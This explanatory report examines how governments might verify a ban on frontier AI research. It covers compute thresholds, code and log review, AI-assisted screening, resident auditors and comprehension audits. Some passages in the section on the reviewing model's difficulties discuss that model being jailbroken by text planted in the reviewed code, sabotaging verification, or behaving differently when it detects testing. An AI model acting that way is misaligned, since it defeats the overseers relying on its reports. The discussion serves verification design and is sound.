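# Reviewing AI training code to verify restrictions on AI research

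## Research restrictions and the records inspectors would read

Research restrictions, in AI governance, are rules that forbid or supervise the search for better ways of building AI systems. They go further than the more familiar proposals to limit how much computing power a developer may use on one system or who may buy the chips. Supporters want governments to postpone artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until somebody knows how to build it safely. Governments that agreed to such restrictions would want to check that the others were complying. One way is to read the records that AI developers already produce, including the code that trains their models and the logs of their experiments.

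*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and bans some research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

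A year later, in December 2026, no international agreement restricts AI research, and governments have agreed only to more limited steps. In September Beijing and Washington agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, with more talks due in November, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between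 the two countries allow. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September has no legal force, as Kanchwala reported in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). On 3 December the signatories committed to hiring an external auditor by the end of the month and having minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The audits cover the safety of models, and the published commitments do not limit which training methods a company may invent.

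### Why a limit on computing power erodes

To train a model, a developer uses chips to adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, over and over until its output improves. The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps the chips perform, called floating-point operations (FLOP). With a better network design, a better rule for adjusting the parameters or cleaner data, a developer can get the same capability from fewer operations, or more capability from the same number. If a restriction caps operations but not methods, capability will keep rising as the methods improve.

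Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that, historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations today would take C/3ᵗ after t years. The draft agreement caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If research were unrestricted, the largest legal run would match a 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run today after one year, and a 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP run after five. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025 and which the cap would have ruled out.

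The same arithmetic in reverse is worse for inspectors. Under the draft, people may keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. A set of 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes a forbidden run impractical. Dividing by three each year gives the following:

| Years of unrestricted research | Operations needed for what took 10²⁴ at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
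|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

Early in the fifth year, the requirement drops below 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no reporting. The coalition could lower its limits to keep pace, but the limit of sixteen unmonitored chips would have to fall to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. By the third year the limit would be less than one chip, and inspectors would be moving toward policing home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to do so.

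The threefold figure is an average over years in which researchers were free to work on whatever they liked, and nobody knows what rate would hold under a treaty. A different rate would change the dates but not the argument. If the requirement only halved each year, the hundredfold fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take between six and seven years. At fivefold a year it would take a little under three, and at tenfold, two. The bottom rows of the table are open to more serious doubt. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that several of the most consequential innovations bring a different benefit in small training runs than in large ones, so an average from the largest models cannot simply be applied to a set of 16 chips. A cap on computing would also slow research to some degree by itself, because researchers need chips to test ideas, and those who would limit computation alone rely on this effect.

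The average rate of progress also conceals sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues credit a single invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), with a 7.2-fold reduction in the computing power needed, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size might come with hardly any warning, leaving the coalition less time to adjust than a steady decline would. Scher and colleagues also worry that an approach other than deep learning could succeed and need far fewer chips. If that happened, the draft's thresholds would be of little use.

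### The rules in the draft agreement

The draft therefore restricts research as well as computing. It covers four kinds of work: methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capability or dramatically cut the computing it needs; methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites or otherwise getting around the thresholds; advances in manufacturing AI chips; and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

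A verification authority, which the draft names the Coalition Technical Body, would sort restricted research into two classes, prohibited and controlled. No one may carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Controlled research may continue, but the authority monitors it. The boundary between the classes is meant to change over time. In an emergency, the authority's head could change it immediately for thirty days. Keeping the change for longer would require approval from an Executive Council, whose first two members, the United States and China, each hold a veto.

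The agreement divides training runs into three bands by the amount of compute they use. Developers don't have to report runs below 10²² FLOP, which is about a week of training on 16 H100s. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, though the authority may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Models that predate the agreement have a tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP on any further training. Many of these models are already public, so nobody can prevent their use, but a state can still keep people from improving them much.

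The authority reviews code only for training runs in the middle band. Before such a run starts, the state must give the authority access to all the training code and data, with an estimate of the number of operations. The authority's staff read this material at the site or through a secure channel, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be physically present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. They must confirm that the code uses only techniques on a list of approved methods, which the draft calls a "whitelist". The authority would write and maintain this list, which would have to cover a lot because the draft defines training methods to include network architectures, training algorithms, ways of selecting and generating data, and even ways of dividing work among chips.

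With a list of this kind, inspectors need to show only that an unfamiliar method is missing from the list, not that it leads toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also treat a novel method in a declared run as evidence that banned research had already taken place.

The research ban applies at every scale, but the duty to show code begins at 10²² FLOP. Below that threshold, the draft relies mostly on interviewing researchers, checking where they are employed, and placing auditors from the United States and China inside selected high-risk organisations. The draft leaves this list open-ended, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) extends it to 28 candidate methods, including automated screening of companies' code and experiment logs.

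### What the records contain

Training code normally sits in a repository, a folder of programs with a version-control system that records every change. For a language model, the repository contains a definition of the network's architecture; a loss function, which scores the model's errors; an optimiser, which adjusts the parameters to reduce those errors; and a data pipeline, which selects, cleans and orders the text. Other files divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips. An inspector who had a list of approved methods would compare each of these parts with it. The history can be as useful as the current version because it shows who changed which line and when, and often includes ideas that a team tried and dropped.

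Most of that code is general, and a developer can use it to train many different models. A configuration file sets the choices for one run. Suppose it specifies a network of 8 billion parameters, a common optimiser called AdamW, batches of 4 million tokens (fragments of words) and 500,000 steps. An inspector can calculate the size of the run from these figures. Four million tokens times 500,000 steps is 2 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. This run needs approval. If someone changes only the number of steps, from 500,000 to 6 million, the total passes 10²⁴ FLOP and the run is illegal. The file also names the options in use, so an inspector who found an unfamiliar name in place of "AdamW" would read the code behind it.

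An experiment log records the settings of a run or test, the version of the code, the model's error at each stage, the number and type of chips, the hours they ran, and any notes the researchers added. Inspectors can use it to check the configuration file. Suppose the log for the invented run lists 256 H100s, each rated at 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would finish the run in eleven days. If the log shows thirty days, the inspector can ask what the chips were computing for the other nineteen.

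Research also looks different from production in the logs. A company that only wants a finished model trains it at full size, perhaps a few times, while a company looking for a better method does dozens of small runs that differ in a single setting, then repeats the promising ones at larger sizes to see whether the gain lasts. An inspector might notice that pattern without understanding the method. Permitted research produces the same pattern, so it can only be a reason to check what the researchers were varying.

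A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, made during training or at the end. For the invented model, the parameters alone would fill about 16 gigabytes. A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually also includes the optimiser's running totals, so that training can resume. An inspector could reconstruct much of the architecture from the dimensions of the stored tables, and make a fair guess at the type of optimiser from the running totals. The loss function and the failed attempts leave hardly any readable trace. Unlike the other records, a checkpoint lets inspectors test the model itself. If the model is far more capable than its declared computing and methods would explain, something is missing from the declaration. Scher warns that researchers cannot yet predict capability well from the inputs to training, so a surprising result would justify only further questions.

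### Who might break the rules

All of these records are the developer's own, and how useful they are to an inspector depends on who the developer is. Scher considers three kinds of violator.

A covert state project to build superintelligence, similar to the Manhattan Project, would have excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centres, and other governments might not know it existed. Its staff would not give their code to inspectors. Inspectors could review that code only if the project ran short of chips and used its new methods on a monitored cluster, a group of chips whose location and use the authority checks.

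Rogue academics and other small groups lack those resources. Scher expects any progress they make to come slowly, through the contributions of many people, or from finding a new paradigm. Some would act out of conviction and might publish their results, in which case an inspector would do better to read their papers than to look for their code. The threat of prison would deter others. Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut the total effort in frontier research to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

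Scher's examples of established companies are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect. The authorities know about these companies, which are very good at AI development and generally obey the law. An agreement would probably require them to declare themselves and accept monitoring. They would have to give up frontier research but could keep serving their existing models to customers, so they would still have skilled staff, many chips and repositories full of training code. Some of their permitted work would also be close to what the agreement bans.

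## The case for automated review of training code

For companies like these, Scher proposes having an AI system do most of the reading. It would go through the code and logs, report anything that looked like banned research, and pass a case to a human inspector only when necessary. Scher, who works at MIRI and is one of the draft agreement's four authors, made the proposal in June 2026 in a paper for a workshop in Seoul. He addresses only how governments could check for banned research and leaves open which research they should ban.

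### How Scher ranked the options

Scher presents the paper as early work, and it contains no experiments. He drew up a long list of possible mechanisms from legal and arms-control precedents, related fields and his understanding of how AI research is done, then kept the 28 he thought most promising. Eight are for finding or deterring covert projects, twelve for declared developers, five for checking what monitored chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. He ranked the mechanisms within each group by informal judgement, weighing drawbacks such as lost privacy and further engineering against how well each would work on the likely violators. He gives no scores and does not rank one group against another.

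Two of the 28 mechanisms involve reading code, and Scher ranks each first in its group. One is AI-assisted screening of the code at declared developers, which he places just above resident auditors. The other is a review of the training that takes place on monitored clusters. His conclusion singles out both as especially useful, though he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be better at finding covert projects. The ranking is one well-informed researcher's judgment about where to start, and it doesn't show that either kind of review works. Scher also says that some mechanisms, above all those for checking the use of chips, need a lot of research first.

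In an earlier catalogue, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart assigned code review to human inspectors. They rated its feasibility as medium and thought it would take one to two years. They saw no great technical difficulty but worried about privacy and security, and suggested that AI systems might someday help without revealing the code. But those inspectors would only have to confirm that no large training run was under way, which they could often do with a configuration file and a little arithmetic. Finding banned research requires judging whether an idea is new, so the estimate of one to two years is little guide to the 2026 proposal.

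### Screening a developer's code

Under the screening proposal, a declared developer would have to let an AI system examine all the production code that runs its services and all the research code that runs its experiments. Much of the research code never ends up in a product. The system might also read experiment logs and research documents. In Scher's example of a finding, the system reports in a single sentence that some code implements a novel training algorithm and is therefore banned research. Inspectors would receive that sentence without the proprietary details behind it.

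Screening would also cover experiments below the draft's 10²² FLOP threshold for showing code. A team can test a new idea with far less computing than that, but the test still produces code and logs. By reviewing these, a model can flag the idea while the team is still testing it on a few chips, perhaps months before the company tries to train a large model with it.

Programmers already use automated tools to check code. Linters catch simple errors and untidy style, other scanners look for security holes, and newer AI tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor's Bugbot comment on likely bugs. Scher thinks inspectors could adapt some of these. They would need large changes, because a bug checker compares the code with what the programmer seems to have intended, while a compliance checker has to compare it with what the field already knew. Scher gives no figures for how often a reviewing model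 would get this right.

He would combine screening with checks on what people ask AI models to do, because a capable model could plan banned experiments and write their code.

### Reviewing training on monitored clusters

Training review would apply to everyone who uses a monitored cluster, whether or not they have declared themselves developers. They would submit all the code for a training run, and a reviewer would check that every algorithm in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The verification authority could require this for all training or only for runs above a certain size, such as the draft's threshold of 10²² FLOP.

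Automated review is meant to catch a covert group that needs more computing power than its hidden chips provide. To train a large model in a reasonable time, the group would need a large cluster, and almost all of those would be monitored. Scher also cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who observed that many ideas look good in small experiments but disappoint at larger scale. The group might therefore need a large cluster to find out whether its method worked. Once it submitted the code, a reviewer could see that the method was new.

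Reviewing training code catches the results of banned research, but other mechanisms are needed to catch the research itself. Scher acknowledges that review also wouldn't stop a group that can do all its training on hidden chips, but he still thinks keeping new methods off the largest machines is worthwhile.

Scher's catalogue lists a separate mechanism for training data. Better data can make a model more capable even if the code stays the same, and he expects such improvements to be hard to detect or even define.

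### A review from start to finish

Scher's paper and the draft agreement together describe most of a procedure, but some steps require guesswork, and the two documents contain very little about appeals.

In both documents, the company submits its code, and under the draft it does so before training starts. The authority would also approve in advance a set of small changes that the company could make during the run, and the company would report each one it made. Screening has no similar point at which code is submitted, so the reviewing model would have to read new code either as staff wrote it or at regular intervals. Scher does not say which.

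The next step, comparing the code with the list of approved methods, comes from the draft. Scher's paper does not mention the list, and he would instead ask whether a method is known or irrelevant. The draft also has human inspectors make the comparison, so giving that job to a model is this report's own combination of the two proposals. The model would have to judge each part of the code by what it does, regardless of its name. Any part that matches nothing on the list would need a closer look.

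The idea that the verdict should cover only compliance comes from Scher, who does not specify a format. A minimal verdict might identify the run, state whether it passed and, if it failed, name the kind of method responsible, though a rival could learn something even from that. Under the draft's current rules, the verdict could only serve as advice to the American and Chinese inspectors who approve each run.

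Scher's paper also calls for escalation to a human when needed, but does not specify when that is. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this escalation as a main attraction of automated review. Two obvious cases for it are a method the model cannot match to the list and a piece of code it cannot understand. Inspectors would also be wise to read a random sample of the code that passed, since they would otherwise never learn what the model was missing.

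Scher's paper has no appeal procedure for companies. The draft's procedure covers only disputes between states. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and the Executive Council can step in if that fails. A company can ask the authority's research division to clarify or change the boundaries of restricted research. A fair procedure would probably need more, including a hearing before people who did not make the original decision.

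An American company might have a constitutional claim to something similar. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a system of government approvals may raise questions of procedural due process, the principle that the state must follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property. MIRI, which also lists the study under the title *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls it a starting point for further work.

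To appeal, a company would also need to know why its code was not approved, but the short verdict that protects its secrets would not explain this. The reviewing model could give detailed reasons to the company, which already knows its own code, and only the result to the inspectors.

### A translation model with four changes

Suppose a company needs approval to train a 3-billion-parameter model to translate between forty languages. Training it on 2 trillion tokens will take about 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. An earlier version used only methods on the approved-methods list, but the company has since made four changes. Neither Scher nor the draft works through a case like this, so the verdicts are inferences from their rules.

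The company cannot get its changes approved just by pointing out that the model only translates. The draft's exemption for research on particular applications does not waive the list for runs of this size, although the authority may make exceptions. There is good reason for caution, because Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to do translation.

| Change | Scher's test: known or irrelevant? | The draft's test: on the list? |
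|---|---|---|
| New learning rate | Pass | Pass |
| Faster implementation of the same mathematics | Pass | Pass, unless it divides the work among chips in an unlisted way |
| Published attention variant | Pass, if published before the agreement | Pass only if listed |
| Unpublished optimiser | Fail | Fail |

The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step, and the company has lowered it from 0.0003 to 0.0002. Developers routinely adjust this number, and doing so doesn't change the training method, so the reviewing model should pass the change. The authority might include it among the small changes that companies may make during a run. If the company had invented a new rule for varying the rate during training, the reviewing model would have to examine the rule, because the draft counts training algorithms as methods.

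In the faster implementation, engineers have rewritten part of the program so that the chips spend less time moving numbers in and out of memory. The run needs the same number of operations but finishes sooner. A reviewer can test the claim by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs, allowing for rounding. The change should pass if the outputs match.

It has some bearing on the agreement, because a person with 16 unmonitored chips could use the same trick to get more done in a week. But Scher and colleagues assume that those chips already work at half their rated speed, so better programming could at most double their output. A rewrite that let the company spread its training over many unmonitored sites would matter more, because the draft specifically restricts research on that.

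The attention variant is harder to judge. Attention is the part of a transformer that works out how much each token should draw on the others, and researchers have published many versions of it. If this one appeared before the agreement, it passes Scher's test because it was already known. The draft is stricter. It counts architectures as methods, so inspectors would have to refuse even a famous variant that the authority had not listed. Common variants would probably be on the list already, but a company using an obscure one might have to wait while the authority decided whether to add it.

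The date of publication matters because Scher expects some violators to publish their work. If a reviewer treated every published method as known, a violator could make a banned method acceptable by posting it online. The authority would need a cut-off date, which Scher does not propose.

The optimiser fails both tests. The company invented it and never published it, so it is neither known nor on the list. The company would also struggle to show that the optimiser is irrelevant to frontier AI, because an optimiser that can train a translation model can usually train a chatbot too. The reviewing model should report an unlisted optimiser and send the case to a human.

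The company can then go back to its old optimiser and submit the run again, but it may still have broken the research ban. Scher and colleagues would treat the new method as evidence that it had. But the company may have invented the optimiser before the agreement and kept it as a trade secret, in which case the version history should show when the code first appeared. Many new optimisers are also no better than existing ones, and if this is one of them, the draft's restriction on major improvements would not cover it. A human inspector would have to go through the experiment logs to find out.

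If this company were a declared developer, screening should have found the optimiser when somebody first tested it. But if it were a small translation firm that nobody had thought to monitor, outsiders might first see the optimiser during the training review.

### Why software should do the reading

People could not read all the code that Scher and colleagues want screened. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. Suppose each researcher changes the code twice a day and an inspector needs fifteen minutes to understand each change. Those two figures are invented to give a sense of scale. At that rate, the reading would take 2,500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 300 inspectors. If a model reviewed every change and referred one in a hundred to inspectors, three or four of them could keep up.

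The inspectors would also have to know frontier AI well enough to recognise a new idea. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, so the authority would be recruiting from the same small group it was supposed to watch. The amount of code to review would probably grow as well. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much or perhaps all of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, and they could produce code much faster than any team of inspectors could read it.

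Privacy is the other main reason for automation. A Chinese inspector who read an American company's repository would learn how the company trains its models and would remember it afterwards. The same is true of an American inspector in China. Companies would object on commercial grounds, and the exposure would also work against one of the agreement's aims. Scher wants to stop knowledge of advanced training methods from spreading, and points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. A large staff of human code readers would give those secrets another way to spread. A reviewing model that reported only violations would expose much less.

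Software that reads everything at a company could also be abused. Scher warns that governments could use badly safeguarded mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. This is a particular concern for screening, because a government that controlled the reviewing model's instructions could have it search for things other than violations.

Scher also makes a legal argument, although it supports automated review less directly. Citing his work with Alex Mark, he says that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. If an AI system wrote the code, inspectors could record every step of its work without closely monitoring an employee. The argument does not help when an employee wrote the code, even if the review is automated.

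Automated review would not remove the main American objections to a research ban. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, probably covers the algorithms behind AI models, though not the models' weights (their trained parameters). They call the classification of AI research a classic prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it occurs. American courts are very reluctant to allow such restraints. A company could make the same objection whether a person or a program had flagged its code.

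### The difficulties Scher concedes

One of the two difficulties Scher names with screening is that outside inspectors would have to verify that the right review happened every time it was supposed to. They would need to know that the agreed model had reviewed all the code using the agreed instructions, and that nobody had altered its findings.

Automation makes a review harder to trust in one respect. Inspectors who read the code themselves at least know that somebody has read it, but if they only receive the result "no violations found", they have to trust everything that produced it. The company might interfere with the reviewing model if it runs on the company's computers. Running the model on the authority's computers instead requires the code to leave the company, which gives up some of the privacy that made automation attractive.

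Withheld code is less of a problem for training review than for screening. A large run on a monitored cluster cannot lawfully begin without approval, so inspectors who see the chips training can ask for the approval and the review behind it. When a company leaves a folder out of screening, there is no visible sign, so inspectors would need some independent way to tell how much code the company had.

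The other difficulty is trusting the reviewing model. Scher wants it to be good at the task, immune to jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model ignore its rules) and free of any tendency to sabotage the verification. Jailbreaks are a concern because the company under review writes the material that the model reads, including the comments and notes in the code. Sabotage is a concern because the draft agreement exists precisely because its authors do not think anyone can reliably control the aims of advanced AI, so they have little reason to assume that the reviewing model is an exception.

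Testing the reviewing model beforehand would provide only limited assurance. Discussing capability tests, Scher says the field lacks methods that remain reliable when a model can tell it is being tested. A reviewing model might therefore behave well in trials and differently during real inspections. The United States and China would also have to agree on which model to use, and many of the obvious suppliers would be the companies under inspection. Each government could instead run its own model on the same code and send any conflicting results to human inspectors. That would reduce the need for trust, but it would double the number of systems with access to the company's secrets.

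The skill requirement conflicts with another part of Scher's catalogue. A model that can tell a new optimiser from a disguised old one must understand AI research well, so it might also be able to do some. Scher would like governments to prevent the development of models that can automate banned research. He suggests, for example, that an agreement might limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research skill. A model trained under those rules would probably be a poor code reviewer. The authority could keep a more capable model trained before the agreement and guard it closely, but Scher does not discuss how to reconcile the two aims.

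## The case for resident auditors and kept records

Inspectors might still have questions after reading a complete and accurate repository. The files might show when the translation company's unlisted optimiser was written and whether it worked, but they might not show why the team wanted it. The engineers who wrote it could probably explain that in ten minutes. Reading the repository also won't reveal a team that keeps its work somewhere else, but an auditor who works in the building might notice that six optimiser specialists have submitted nothing since March.

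Scher proposes that the verification authority place auditors full-time inside selected organisations, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He also proposes that inspectors interview researchers, perhaps with the researcher's own government overseeing the interview to prevent misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

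The nuclear comparison makes resident auditing look somewhat easier than it would be. A power plant has a fixed design and written procedures, so a resident inspector can check the operators' work against them. Researchers change their plans whenever an experiment surprises them, and an auditor would have to learn most of what matters by talking to them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar point about safety evaluators in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that employees "help you find your blind spots."

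In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn safety auditors against judging a whole company by one component alone. They recommend that auditors examine how a company allocates its computing power and makes decisions, as well as its models. An inspector would make the same mistake by treating a clean code repository as proof that a company did no banned research.

### Code that nobody has read

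An interview is useful only if someone present understands the work, and AI companies can no longer assume that someone will. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure of 75 per cent for new code, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said 80 per cent. The companies reported these figures themselves and may not all be measuring the same thing. Google says its engineers approve the code, but a person can approve code without reading much of it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote this year that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

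Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collected these statements and then tried to measure whether human reviewers were keeping up. They studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. They looked at pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that colleagues can comment on before merging them. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The sample contained 54,000 merged pull requests from the first quarter of 2024 and 162,000 from the second quarter of 2026. To treat old and new changes alike, they counted only reviews and comments that arrived within eight weeks.

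The share of pull requests with traces of AI coding tools, such as a signature line or the name of a bot account, rose from 3 per cent at the end of 2025 to 17 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The true share with AI-written changes must be higher, because some tools leave no trace. Over the whole period, the amount of code that the median regular contributor submitted each quarter almost tripled.

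| Type of change | Share with a human review, early 2024 | Same, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Same, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| From bulk accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The bulk accounts are the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much of that code an AI wrote. The comment rates cover only changes that a human reviewed.

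Two findings make the review rates less alarming. The gap in review rates between AI-written and other changes disappears when the researchers weight repositories by number of contributors instead of volume of changes. The sharp fall for bulk accounts comes largely from repositories that were not active throughout the study. In the 332 repositories that were, people still reviewed 44 per cent of bulk changes in June 2026.

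The drop in comments is better supported, though much of it comes from larger changes. Calculated from the monthly counts, the average reviewed change with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Nobody knows whether the same is happening inside the big companies, which publish no measure of how well their staff understand what AI systems produce.

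### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy called the comprehension audit, which resembles a thesis defence. Outside auditors would spend time learning a company's systems, then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases and choose contributions to examine. A contribution is a piece of work with a purpose, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment, and may include hundreds of code changes and hundreds of runs by AI agents. The people who directed the work and accepted the result would have to answer for all of it, including the parts an AI did. Auditors would pick some contributions at random and others because of a warning sign, such as a team tripling its code output while its reviewers comment less.

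The auditors read the code, design documents and results without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting might last ninety minutes. Contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They must say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work. Nobody has to know everything, as long as someone present can explain each important aspect.

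How much they must know depends on the subject:

| Tier | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process, including why the team made its main decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, where nobody has to explain more than the field can |

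The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing the gaps, or a failure. One critical gap means a failure. The company must then pause the release, including for internal use, of every system that depends on the contribution until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. The company can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals are not supposed to be disciplined or marked down in their performance reviews for a failure.

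The paper includes an invented example, drafted by an AI model and edited by the researchers, of a team whose software runs many experiments and promotes the best resulting model. The team explains the design fluently. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the team's leader says the software would exclude it. In fact, the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could promote a model from a broken run, and the team fails the audit. In a second example, an engineer reruns a test without finding out why the first result was odd. The engineer passes despite this poor analysis because they knew what the team had done and could discuss it.

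### Using the examination to check a research ban

Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for safety assurance, so that companies would stop building on work that nobody understands. The audits do not check whether the work is permitted, so a researcher who had invented a banned optimiser would probably explain it well and pass.

Inspectors could still borrow the format by asking researchers what they tried first, why they dropped it and why they changed the loss function. These questions are a good way to find out what the researchers were trying to do, and inspectors could then compare the answers with the version history and experiment logs. To mislead them, several people would have to give the same false account at short notice, and it would have to fit records they might not have looked at for months.

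Auditors would also learn something useful if a team could not explain its own code. If an AI agent wrote the code, it may have introduced a new training method without anyone noticing, and the company would have no basis for claiming that it had complied with the ban.

A comprehension audit would be hard to keep blameless under a research ban. Engineers can admit ignorance in such an audit because nobody will punish them. Under a ban, an engineer who answered honestly might be confessing to a crime, so lawyers would attend the meetings and engineers would give shorter answers.

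Random selection would also work badly for finding banned research. If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance. When a tenth would fail, 22 audits give a 90 per cent chance. That is enough to discover that a company is losing track of its own work, which is what the researchers had in mind. Banned research would be much rarer. If it appeared in one contribution in 200, inspectors would need about 460 audits for a 90 per cent chance of finding it, even if they recognised it every time. At two audits a week, the pace the researchers suggest for a pilot, that would take more than four years. Inspectors would need another way to choose what to audit, such as automated screening.

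### Plans, records and signatures

Some of Scher's other mechanisms would give inspectors evidence of what a research group intended without anyone living on site. He ranks them below resident auditors, but they are cheaper.

Organisations could be required to register their research plans with the verification authority before they start. This would mostly catch people about to break the rules by accident, but it would also take away an excuse, because a company that then carried out banned research would have done so either with the authority's mistaken approval or by going around the process, which would itself be a serious violation. American universities already submit studies on human subjects to review boards, and drug companies register clinical trials. Both processes are slow, but Scher thinks automation could make registration of AI research much faster. He concedes that it is hard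 to predict where a line of research will lead.

In a comment to the US government, Anthropic (2023) suggested a narrower measure, a confidential registry of large training runs. Before training began, developers would enter the model's specifications, the type of computing infrastructure, the expected completion date and their safety plans. The registry would miss the small experiments in which most new methods start.

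Scher would also require organisations to keep meeting notes, code changes and a record of what their chips were computing, and to hand over selected parts when inspectors ask. He expects companies to accept this more readily than resident auditors, but considers it weaker evidence. The company writes the records, so someone could enter false information from the start, even if inspectors could detect later tampering. Inspectors could compare the records with evidence that is harder to fake, such as the products the company has released.

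Signed attestations would be the cheapest of these measures. Every so often, five or more employees from different divisions would sign a statement that the organisation was neither doing nor planning any banned research. This is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of American companies to certify their financial reports each quarter, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher says this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. It might do more at an ordinary company, where an employee who doubted the statement would have to choose between refusing to sign and committing a crime. But where AI agents do most of the research, employees may be signing statements about work they have never read.

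The records are more useful together. Suppose a registered plan describes a comparison of three published optimisers, while the experiment log shows forty runs of a fourth. Neither document looks suspicious by itself, but an auditor who has read both knows whom to interview and what to ask.

### What auditors can see today

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best that companies and auditors currently manage, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend that the most advanced companies move soon to AAL-2, where auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant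 deception by the company.

This is a problem for using resident auditors to police a research ban. An auditor can usefully check a cooperative company's safety claims at AAL-2. But rival governments would want to know whether a company was deceiving them, perhaps with its own government's help, and that would require something close to AAL-4.

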